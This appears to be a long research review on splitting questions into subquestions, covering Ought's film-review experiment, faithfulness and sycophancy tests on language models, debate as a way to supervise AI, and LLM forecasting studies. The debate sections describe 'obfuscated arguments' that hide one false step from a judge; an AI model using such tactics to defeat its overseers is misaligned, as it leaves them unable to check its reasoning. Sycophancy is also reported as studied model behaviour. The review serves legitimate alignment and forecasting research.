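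EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports an early test on a language model, in which GPT-3 could do some arithmetic tasks only when they were decomposed. Most arguments, however, can't be split by known rules the way arithmetic can.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together work out if its conclusion is true. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true, and then argued for it even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals.

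The judges did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes and gave the probability that it was true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and gave the probability that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a step passed if a chosen percentile of their probabilities was above a threshold. The researchers used a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed.

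The analysis covers 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. The table shows results for trees with two levels of evidence. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Percentile of judgments | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
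|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the settings in the first row, the method accepted ten true claims and one false one. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 0.80. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered the precision from 0.91 to 0.83. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Trees with one level of evidence reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36 after similar fitting, so the experiment does not show that the second level helped.

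The other settings did worse because the judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average probability was usually above 50% even for false claims, so taking the median discarded the judgments of the few sceptics who had noticed a problem. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so one sceptic can reject a step. This stops most false claims but also many true ones, especially under the weakest-link rule. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps passed independently, a recall of 0.42 would mean that each step in a true claim's tree passed about 81% of the time.

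### Why judges missed absent evidence

Ought examined nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. None of them covered whether the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was in fact pleased that people were seeing the film's artistic treatment of history.

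The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in the review lists what the review leaves out. Ought proposes letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals.

In other cases, the missing information was in the review but did not fit into a short quote. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were spread over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. Ought puts the claim's probability above 0.6 given the quote and below 0.1 given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quote can therefore reason well and still be wrong.

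The experiment shows that checking separate steps can catch some bad arguments. It is weak evidence about harder arguments, because Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees.

### Faithfulness in a language model

Radhakrishnan and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2023, using a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They studied faithfulness, which is how well a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They compared factored decomposition, in which the model writes subquestions, answers them in fresh contexts and recombines the answers, with chain of thought, with answering subquestions in one context, and with answering immediately after seeing solved examples. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

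| Measure | Answering at once | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost when the answer to every example was "A" | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 (a gain) |
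| Average of the two losses | 10.5 | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts, the factored method, was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. On elementary science questions, which often need no intermediate steps, it scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for answering directly.

The researchers had the model put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, rewrite everything after it, and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. The answer changed more often when the subquestions had separate contexts. In a related test, the researchers cut the reasoning short, and the model needed more of it to reach its usual answer when the contexts were separate. Both results are useful to a supervisor, because they suggest that the answer depends more on the steps the supervisor can see. They also suggest a risk to accuracy,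 since a genuine mistake in a sub-answer is more likely to carry through to the final answer.

The averages for biased prompts combine two tests. Examples whose answer was always "A" had little effect on any method that used written reasoning. Most of the difference comes from the test in which the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct. On that test, answering subquestions in one context lost more accuracy than chain of thought did, so writing subquestions did not protect the model unless it answered them without seeing the user's suggestion.

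In one of their examples, the question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A user may suggest that he could, but the suggestion is absent when the model's context contains only "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" The suggestion is present when the model writes the subquestions and again when it recombines the answers, which probably explains why the factored method still lost 9.2 points.

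These figures also show when separate contexts would pay for themselves in accuracy alone. If a share w of prompts contains a wrong suggestion, the two methods are equally accurate when

86.0 − 21.3w = 81.8 − 9.2w

which gives w ≈ 0.35. Unless users mislead the model in more than a third of their questions, chain of thought gets more answers right. The argument for separate contexts in this experiment therefore depends on how much a supervisor values being able to check the reasoning.

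### What isolation removes

A fresh context also removes irrelevant material that can harm reasoning even when it does not suggest an answer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when two unrelated problems shared one message, and by 2.5 to 10 points when a long passage of Shakespeare came before a single problem.

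The models checked their work less when given the extra text, though they did not seem confused by it. In one test, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem, and in 46% of cases after 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. A model that answers several subquestions in one context may face a similar problem, although earlier sub-answers are usually more relevant than the text used in this test.

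Models can also be biased toward their own earlier work. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that AI agents doing web research tend to rationalize the searches they have already made. It also reports that a model working in a separate context is better at rejecting irrelevant pages than the agent itself, even when the agent is told to filter aggressively. The test covered only 50 queries. In planning tasks, *Planning with Transformers* (2026) likewise reports fewer failures when each step receives only the context it needs.

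### What isolation loses

The same separation can hide useful information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's excessive tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe. In its experiments, removing a tiny set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, sharply reduced sycophancy but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Hiding text is different from removing weights, but it involves a similar trade-off. A fresh context that hides a user's wrong guess would also hide a correct warning that the committee has a new chair.

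Some subquestions also make no sense without the main question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote such subquestions, received no useful answer, and asked them again without fixing them. Even a clear subquestion can get conflicting answers. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent sends queries to subagents that each see the query and one piece of a long text. In one example, the lead agent accepted a short, direct-looking answer, Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark, although another subagent had returned evidence against it. In other cases, it asked more specific questions and reconciled the results.

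Leaving a condition out of a subquestion can change the forecast. The forecaster gave the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.70 chance in the upper house if the lower house passes it. Suppose a model in a fresh context sees only "Will the upper house pass the Clean Rivers Bill?" A sensible answer is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, because the lower house may not pass the bill. If the system multiplies this by the other two probabilities, it counts the risk in the lower house twice and gets 0.80 × 0.56 × 0.90 ≈ 0.40 instead of 0.50. To prevent this, the model has to write the condition into the subquestion.

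Developers now use isolated contexts in ordinary products, partly to save space. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose subagents each have their own context, instructions and permissions.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested a system that lets a model divide a long document among several contexts. Untrained models did better when they received the whole document, so the researchers trained a small model on demonstrations of good ways to divide the work. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had left open whether training could reduce the loss of accuracy from separate contexts. This result suggests that models at least need to be taught how to divide the work.

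### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full 2023 experiment on reasoning models. The closest is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models without search access on 1,433 factual questions from six test sets. The models answered directly, with all the subquestions in a single call, or with each subquestion in a separate call. The table gives simple averages across the six sets for four of the models.

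| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one call | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Subquestions helped the weaker model a great deal, whether it answered them in one call or in separate calls. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, subquestions in one call made almost no difference, while separate calls lowered scores by three to four points. GPT-5.1's largest drop was 7.8 points, on the MuSiQue set. The gap between one context and several is close to the 3.8 points that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found with a much older model.

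The researchers supplied the subquestions and checked them by hand, so poor decomposition does not explain the loss. They also separated the calls more strictly than the 2023 method did, because the model never saw the main question, even at the final step. The main question may help a model recall the right fact or choose between two meanings of a subquestion.

Madhwal and colleagues did not use misleading prompts, so their results do not show whether isolation still protects newer models from such prompts. Written reasoning may already provide some of that protection. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares models' responses to biased prompts with and without chain of thought, and concludes that reasoning reduces sycophancy but also masks it. Isolation would then have less sycophancy to remove, but a supervisor who reads the reasoning would find the rest harder to spot.

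Separate calls can still help detect errors. Madhwal and colleagues had models reply "I don't know" when their direct and decomposed answers disagreed. Disagreement identified wrong answers better than standard uncertainty measures did. A less accurate method can therefore serve as a second opinion, provided it does not make all the same mistakes.

### Do hard problems factor?

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that most hard problems can be split into small tasks. In an essay he presents as deliberately one-sided, he argues that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up intellectual work. He gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually write a better contract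 than the two of them together. Each person's decisions depend on details only the other knows.

Wentworth cites another of Ought's experiments, in which people worked in relay on programming puzzles. Each had a few minutes to make progress and write notes in a shared document for the next person. According to a participant he spoke to, people spent most of their time catching up and repeated each other's work. Eventually, one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a few minutes.

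One reader added an example from engineering. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to realize that the customer needs something slightly different. Someone who knows only about the laser will not find that solution, and whoever split up the project could not have known which parts would prove connected.

Other readers thought the comparison with companies was too pessimistic, because copies of one model have no careers to protect. They also argued that developers who find a good way to divide the work can give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. One of these readers had predicted that the relay would fail, because explaining a half-finished solution takes longer than the time allowed. He would have been more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes.

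*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also offers a theoretical reply. It proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that using it can exponentially reduce the context needed. The proof does not show that a model can find such a decomposition, or that a person would understand the parts. Any computer program breaks down into tiny operations that are easy to check, but a supervisor who checks them one at a time learns little about whether the program does what its user wants.

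Wentworth accepts that some problems factor well, as production lines show. He objects to relying on factoring for all of AI alignment, where a single important subproblem that does not split could ruin the plan. A forecaster can use subquestions where they help and judge the rest directly, so forecasting does not require every problem to factor.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even when a problem does split into clear steps, people may be unable to find a false one. This became a concern in research on debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, the debaters break an argument into subclaims and follow one disputed subclaim at a time,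 so the judge only has to examine a small part of the argument. This works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the argument.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that people playing the dishonest side in debates about physics could often prevent this by building "obfuscated arguments". Such an argument has many steps, only a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

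For example, a quick test can prove that a very large number has factors even when nobody can find them. A dishonest debater can split the possible factors into many ranges and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest argument looks so different. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

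In a recipe from formal logic, someone defending a claim G chooses an unrelated statement B that is about 50% likely to be true, then makes two claims that together imply G.

| G | B | "If B, then G" | "If the previous claim is true, then G" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | **False** | True |
| False | False | True | **False** |

If G is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and finding it requires knowing whether B is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using a new unrelated statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

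The weakest-link rule that Ought used fails here because every claim has the same probability of being true, 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999. Multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.37, but the true probability that all the claims hold is zero. If the errors always occurred together, the same figures would give the whole argument a probability of 0.999. A judge with perfectly calibrated answers to the separate subquestions can therefore infer almost nothing about the conclusion without also knowing how the errors are related.

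The same problem can arise in iterated amplification, even without a dishonest opponent, if a model chooses a decomposition that includes questions it cannot answer. A supervisor may be unable to tell this decomposition from a sound one without examining the whole tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side does not have to find the false step. A prover, Alice, splits her argument into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if his estimates in the next round show an error in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

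Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 0.10 chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.10. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice gains little from errors this small. Bob only needs to be reasonable about his uncertainty, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this takes him little more computation than Alice uses.

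An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires two assumptions. The first is that she can correctly answer every subquestion in her own decomposition. The second is stability, meaning that small errors in the sub-answers have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a low value of ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which makes ρ equal to 4, no matter how many studies there are. In a conjunctive chain, one wrong answer is enough, so ρ equals the number of conditions.

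The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the decomposition. For an argument that splits into two necessary halves at each of ten levels, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048, so training would need thousands of debates to get a useful signal. That is little better than searching for the flaw at random. The method is most useful for arguments that combine many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

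The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, but an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. Instability therefore makes the method less useful without letting false conclusions through. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. An earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors.

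The results are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They suggest handling the most fragile arguments separately, using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

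## Do self-posed subquestions improve model forecasts?

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than arguments in a debate because anyone can check whether the event happened once the deadline passes. Only a few experiments have used forecasts to test whether subquestions help, and their results differ, partly because only some let the model search for new information.

### The FutureSearch experiment

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, drew 500 questions at random from the 1,499 their agents had written and forecast each one twice. For the ordinary forecast, GPT-5 searched the web and summarized what it found, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a probability based on this summary, without searching. For the second forecast, an agent also wrote three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each of these, and Gemini 3 Pro received this research and the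 resulting forecasts along with the original summary.

| Measure | Ordinary research | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 95% interval for the Brier score | 0.122 to 0.161 | 0.115 to 0.149 |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Discrimination term (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

An improvement of 0.009 is worth having. For comparison, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster, with the same research, improved the score on the full set of questions from 0.149 to 0.134.

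The two intervals overlap almost completely, but this is weak evidence against a difference. Both methods faced the same questions, and each interval is wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others. Bosse and colleagues also resampled the 500 questions with replacement 10,000 times, and the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant in the abstract, but a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level would require about 97.5%. If the gain stayed at 0.009, about 760 questions would be enough to reach that level.

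Later research may have helped the subquestions slightly. GPT-5 researched the main questions on 21 October 2025 and the subquestions on 23 October, with some retries on 27 October. Two days is about 3% of the time left until the last deadline, at the end of December, but a few decisive news reports can change an average. Moving 18 of the 500 forecasts from 50% to certainty in the right direction would have been enough to produce the whole gain. The delay probably did not settle that many questions, especially as the agents researching the subquestions did not know what the main questions were.

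The extra research is a more serious problem. A question with four subquestions received five rounds of research instead of one, and there was no third group in which GPT-5 researched the main question five times. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of subquestions from the effect of additional research. Bosse and colleagues ran it to show that extra effort improves forecasts on their questions.

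### Better calibration but weaker discrimination

The whole improvement came from calibration, while discrimination became slightly worse. Calibration is easier to fix afterwards, as with Ben's forecasts. Perfect recalibration would remove the calibration term from both scores, leaving 0.141 − 0.026 = 0.115 for the ordinary forecasts and 0.132 − 0.008 = 0.124 for those with subquestions. The ordinary forecasts would then be better.

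No real correction is perfect, but simple ones can improve forecasts enough to matter. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, reports that a standard statistical adjustment called Platt scaling improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Although those were different questions, the result suggests that a simple correction might improve forecasts as much as several extra rounds of research.

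The calibration and discrimination terms are less certain than the overall score because they depend on sorting 500 forecasts into ten bins. With ordinary research, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration term on all 1,499 questions was 0.013, half its value on the 500. The loss of discrimination could easily be due to chance.

Subquestions could plausibly improve calibration by reducing a bias towards yes. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested all had this bias, with average forecasts of 37% to 42% when only 29% of the events happened. The researchers noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. A subquestion about which approvals are still outstanding may make a model less likely to assume that the plan will go ahead on time. This would lower many forecasts that were too high, but it would not necessarily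 help the model tell which plans will succeed.

### Changing the prompt without adding search

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) changed only the instructions and gave the models no search tools. They used 100 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In the first study, four models answered each question under a control prompt that asked only for a probability and under 37 variations of that prompt.

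With the event decomposition prompt, the model had to break its forecast into key events or factors, estimate a probability for each and combine them. With the Fermi prompt, it had to estimate the main components, as Tetlock recommends to human forecasters. A second study tested longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements, and the p-values are adjusted for the number of prompts tested.

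| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Out of 100 similar cases", how many? | −0.014 | 0.774 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | 0.774 |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | 0.774 |
| Split the forecast into time periods | −0.008 | 0.774 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 0.774 |
| Fermi estimation | +0.008 | 0.774 |
| Conditional odds (second study) | +0.023 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Below 0.001 |

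Neither event decomposition nor Fermi estimation differed significantly from the control. The reported statistics imply a 95% range for event decomposition from about 0.004 better than the control to 0.018 worse, which would make a gain as large as FutureSearch's unlikely. But a simpler analysis of the same data puts the average change at only 0.002 worse, with a range that extends to 0.011 better. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a benefit but does not firmly rule out a modest one.

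The results also bear on the worry that chains of conditions make forecasts too low. Event decomposition did not lower the average forecast, which was 46.0% compared with 45.3% for the control prompt. This is only limited evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because the prompt's "key events or factors" do not have to form a chain. Decomposition did move forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13.4 points to 16.7. Chain of thought moved them about as far and had better scores, but the study did not test those two prompts directly against each other.

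These models also had little useful information. Their average Brier scores in the first study were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%. One question was whether the French airport of Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Without a weather forecast, splitting that question up adds little information.

### Two prompts that did harm

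Experienced human forecasters wrote the conditional-odds prompt. It asks the model for initial odds, then for two or three related statements that would make the event more or less likely if true. The model gives new odds assuming each statement is true, and finally an overall judgment.

The prompt doesn't ask for much of the information that conditioning requires. In the Clean Rivers example, it would ask for the bill's chance if the coalition survives its confidence vote, 0.60, but not for the chance that the coalition survives or the bill's chance if it doesn't, which are also needed to reach the forecast of 0.50. A model that thinks mostly of events that make an outcome more likely will therefore collect high conditional probabilities with nothing to offset them. This may explain why forecasts made with the prompt averaged 50%, while the individual models in the second study averaged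 between 41.5% and 44.8%. The prompt's harm was statistically significant in Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis, but not in their simpler one after adjustment.

The Bayesian prompt told models to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. It produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts, on average 19.9 points from 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Another possible explanation is that they counted overlapping evidence more than once. In two small experiments, Metaculus also found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their descriptions did worse.

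The difficulty persists even when the model has evidence and a program does the calculation. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, replayed the same search results for 80 questions under two methods. In one, a model read each result and wrote a new probability. In the other, a model rated how typical each result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a program combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. The model's own judgment had a Brier score of 0.088, while the best Bayesian version scored 0.117 (lower is better). That version worked best when each piece of evidence counted for about a third of its full weight, as one would expect if the pieces overlapped.

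### niplav's test on GPT-4

An earlier and much smaller test had strongly favoured decomposition. In 2024, niplav tested GPT-4 on 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after the model's training, using one prompt for only a probability and another for a conjunctive chain.

The average log score, which is the logarithm of the probability GPT-4 gave to the actual outcome, improved from −0.439 to −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from 64% to 81%. niplav had put a 75% chance on the direct forecasts scoring better.

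The direct prompt, however, did not allow reasoning, so the test could not separate the effect of decomposition from the effect of thinking in writing. niplav proposed a third prompt that would only ask the model to think step by step, and gave it a 55% chance of beating the decomposition prompt. Results from Schoenegger and colleagues give this guess some support, since chain of thought did better than event decomposition on somewhat newer models.

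The mix of outcomes may also have helped. About 70% of Metaculus questions resolve no, so if chains push probabilities down, they can improve the model's scores without helping it tell which questions will resolve yes.

### Subquestions as a search plan

Subquestions can be useful even if a forecasting system doesn't assign them probabilities. The system can use them to decide what to look up, then judge the main question using the results. A poor subquestion used this way wastes a search, which does less damage than distorting the product of the probabilities, as a poor condition does in a chain of conditions.

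Early systems planned all their searches at the start. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, similar to that of Halawi and colleagues (2024), in which the model writes a handful of queries and then forecasts from the results. In the newer approach, called agentic search, the model reads the results of one query before choosing the next. Least-to-most prompting, which uses a fixed list of subquestions, differs from self-ask in much the same way.

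Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater compared the two approaches on ForecastBench questions, using two commercial search providers. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Method | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
| Three queries written at the start | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Queries chosen along the way | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

Choosing queries along the way instead of following a fixed plan improved the score by about 0.0035 with either provider. Changing the provider made a slightly larger difference. Alur and colleagues suspect that provider A did better because it answers narrow questions directly, while provider B returns web pages with a lot of irrelevant text. With provider B, the fixed plan was barely better than no search, which may help explain why some earlier studies found that search did not improve forecasts.

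These comparisons used events that had already happened, so a search could sometimes reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. In their test on open prediction markets, where the outcome was still unknown, removing search raised the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, to 3.6 times its value with search, according to Metaculus.

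The largest total improvement in the table is 0.009, the same as in the FutureSearch experiment. The match is a coincidence, since the questions and starting points differ, but the comparison shows that better research alone can produce gains of that size.

Alur and colleagues also use subquestions to resolve disagreements. Several agents research and forecast the same question independently, then a supervisor model reads their reasoning and searches for facts that would settle their differences, such as a disputed base rate. When the researchers only asked a model to merge the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. Letting it search for the disputed facts solved this in their tests. In Murphy's preliminary tests on another set of ForecastBench questions, the same idea did worse than averaging.

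Cassi, one of the leading forecasting systems of 2026, combines several of these steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi generates subquestions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast the question, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. In this account, the subquestions guide Cassi's research, while those in the FutureSearch experiment also received their own forecasts.

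### Structure or extra effort

Models forecast better when they think for longer. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that used the same prompt and the same model but different amounts of reasoning. The bot that reasoned more won in every pair. For GPT-5.1, the average score was 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it, on a scale where zero is the average of the competing bots. The pairs answered the same questions, so they are not fully independent, but eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance. The gain did not require extra subquestions, although the models may have posed some in their reasoning.

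Murphy comes closer to testing the effect of structure while holding the amount of search constant. The agent could take up to ten steps, such as running a search or reading a page. One version only kept a record of what it had done. The other also wrote a summary at every step, with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The open questions helped it choose its next search. Both versions had the same tools and limits, and Murphy averaged five runs of each.

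Murphy reports the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Model | Without the summary | Change with the summary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The summary clearly helped the two Gemini models, mostly on questions taken from prediction markets, but GPT-5.4 did not need it. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the summary, worse than the 81.5 it would have scored by repeating the market price it had been shown. With the summary, the forecasts from its five runs also agreed much more closely, so the summary may have kept the model's reasoning from drifting.

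The experiment shows that structure can improve forecasts without additional searches, at least for some models. It provides weaker evidence about subquestions, because the open questions were only one part of the summary and Murphy could not test whether these questions led to better searches. Writing a summary at each step also takes extra text, so the budgets were not completely equal.

FutureSearch did not compare several rounds of research on subquestions with the same number of rounds on the main question, and neither did any of these studies. A third group could receive the subquestions without any new research. Comparing all three groups would show how much of the 0.009 came from splitting the question and how much from doing more work.

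### What builders of forecasting bots report

Surveys of people who enter bots in Metaculus tournaments provide some indirect evidence. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares bots' features with their scores in the spring 2026 tournament. The correlations below are for about 40 bots, and a positive number means bots with more of the feature tended to do better.

| Feature | Correlation with score | p-value |
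|---|---|---|
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Extracts information from web pages | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| Writes and researches subquestions | +0.24 | 0.129 |
| Number of model calls per question | +0.20 | 0.209 |
| Cost per question | +0.17 | 0.300 |
| Estimates base rates explicitly | +0.02 | 0.907 |
| Criticizes its own forecasts | −0.07 | 0.675 |
| Considers scenarios explicitly | −0.10 | 0.518 |

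Among the 41 bots Metaculus analyzed, researching subquestions had a weak positive correlation with the score. With so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. Metaculus tested 33 features, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Builders who research subquestions may also have spent more time on their bots or used better models.

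The overall pattern still suggests that research matters more than structured reasoning. Features that bring in outside information are near the top of the list, while self-criticism and scenarios, which only organize the model's thinking, are at the bottom. Bots also tended to score higher when their builders put more work into research than into reasoning, though this difference was not significant either.

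Results from one season do not always carry over to the next. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 respondents from the autumn 2025 tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with score, according to Metaculus. In the spring, across a wider group of bots, the correlation almost vanished. The autumn winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the other respondents. This is consistent with effort helping, but the calls covered research, forecasting, criticism and aggregation, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

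The bot builders quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* are mostly sceptical of added structure. Several say that finding and understanding information limited their bots more than the prompts did. One found that more structured systems worked worse. Another finished 20th with a simple bot in the autumn and about 63rd in the spring, after adding several features at once, including a step that expanded each question into multiple searches. A third divided the work among subagents and noticed that the main agent could rely too much on their results. Bosse and colleagues warned their final forecaster about anchoring because of the same risk. Few of these builders had tested one change at a time, so their explanations are mostly educated guesses.

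### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Some systems that use subquestions now compete with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Researchers disagree about whether these systems forecast as well as superforecasters do.

In a 2025 Bridgewater study, Alur and colleagues claimed that their system matched superforecasters. On one set of ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In a 2026 review, Metaculus was not convinced by this or similar claims because they rested on events that had already happened. It called the Bridgewater study the best of them but wanted to see such systems succeed on live questions.

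In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concluded that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Its trend from October 2025 had pointed to parity in November 2026. Cassi's system ranked first in the institute's tournament, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual, one-off events.

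This result has weaknesses too. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering new questions. Finding no significant difference also does not show that two groups are equally good, especially when the margins of error are wide. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

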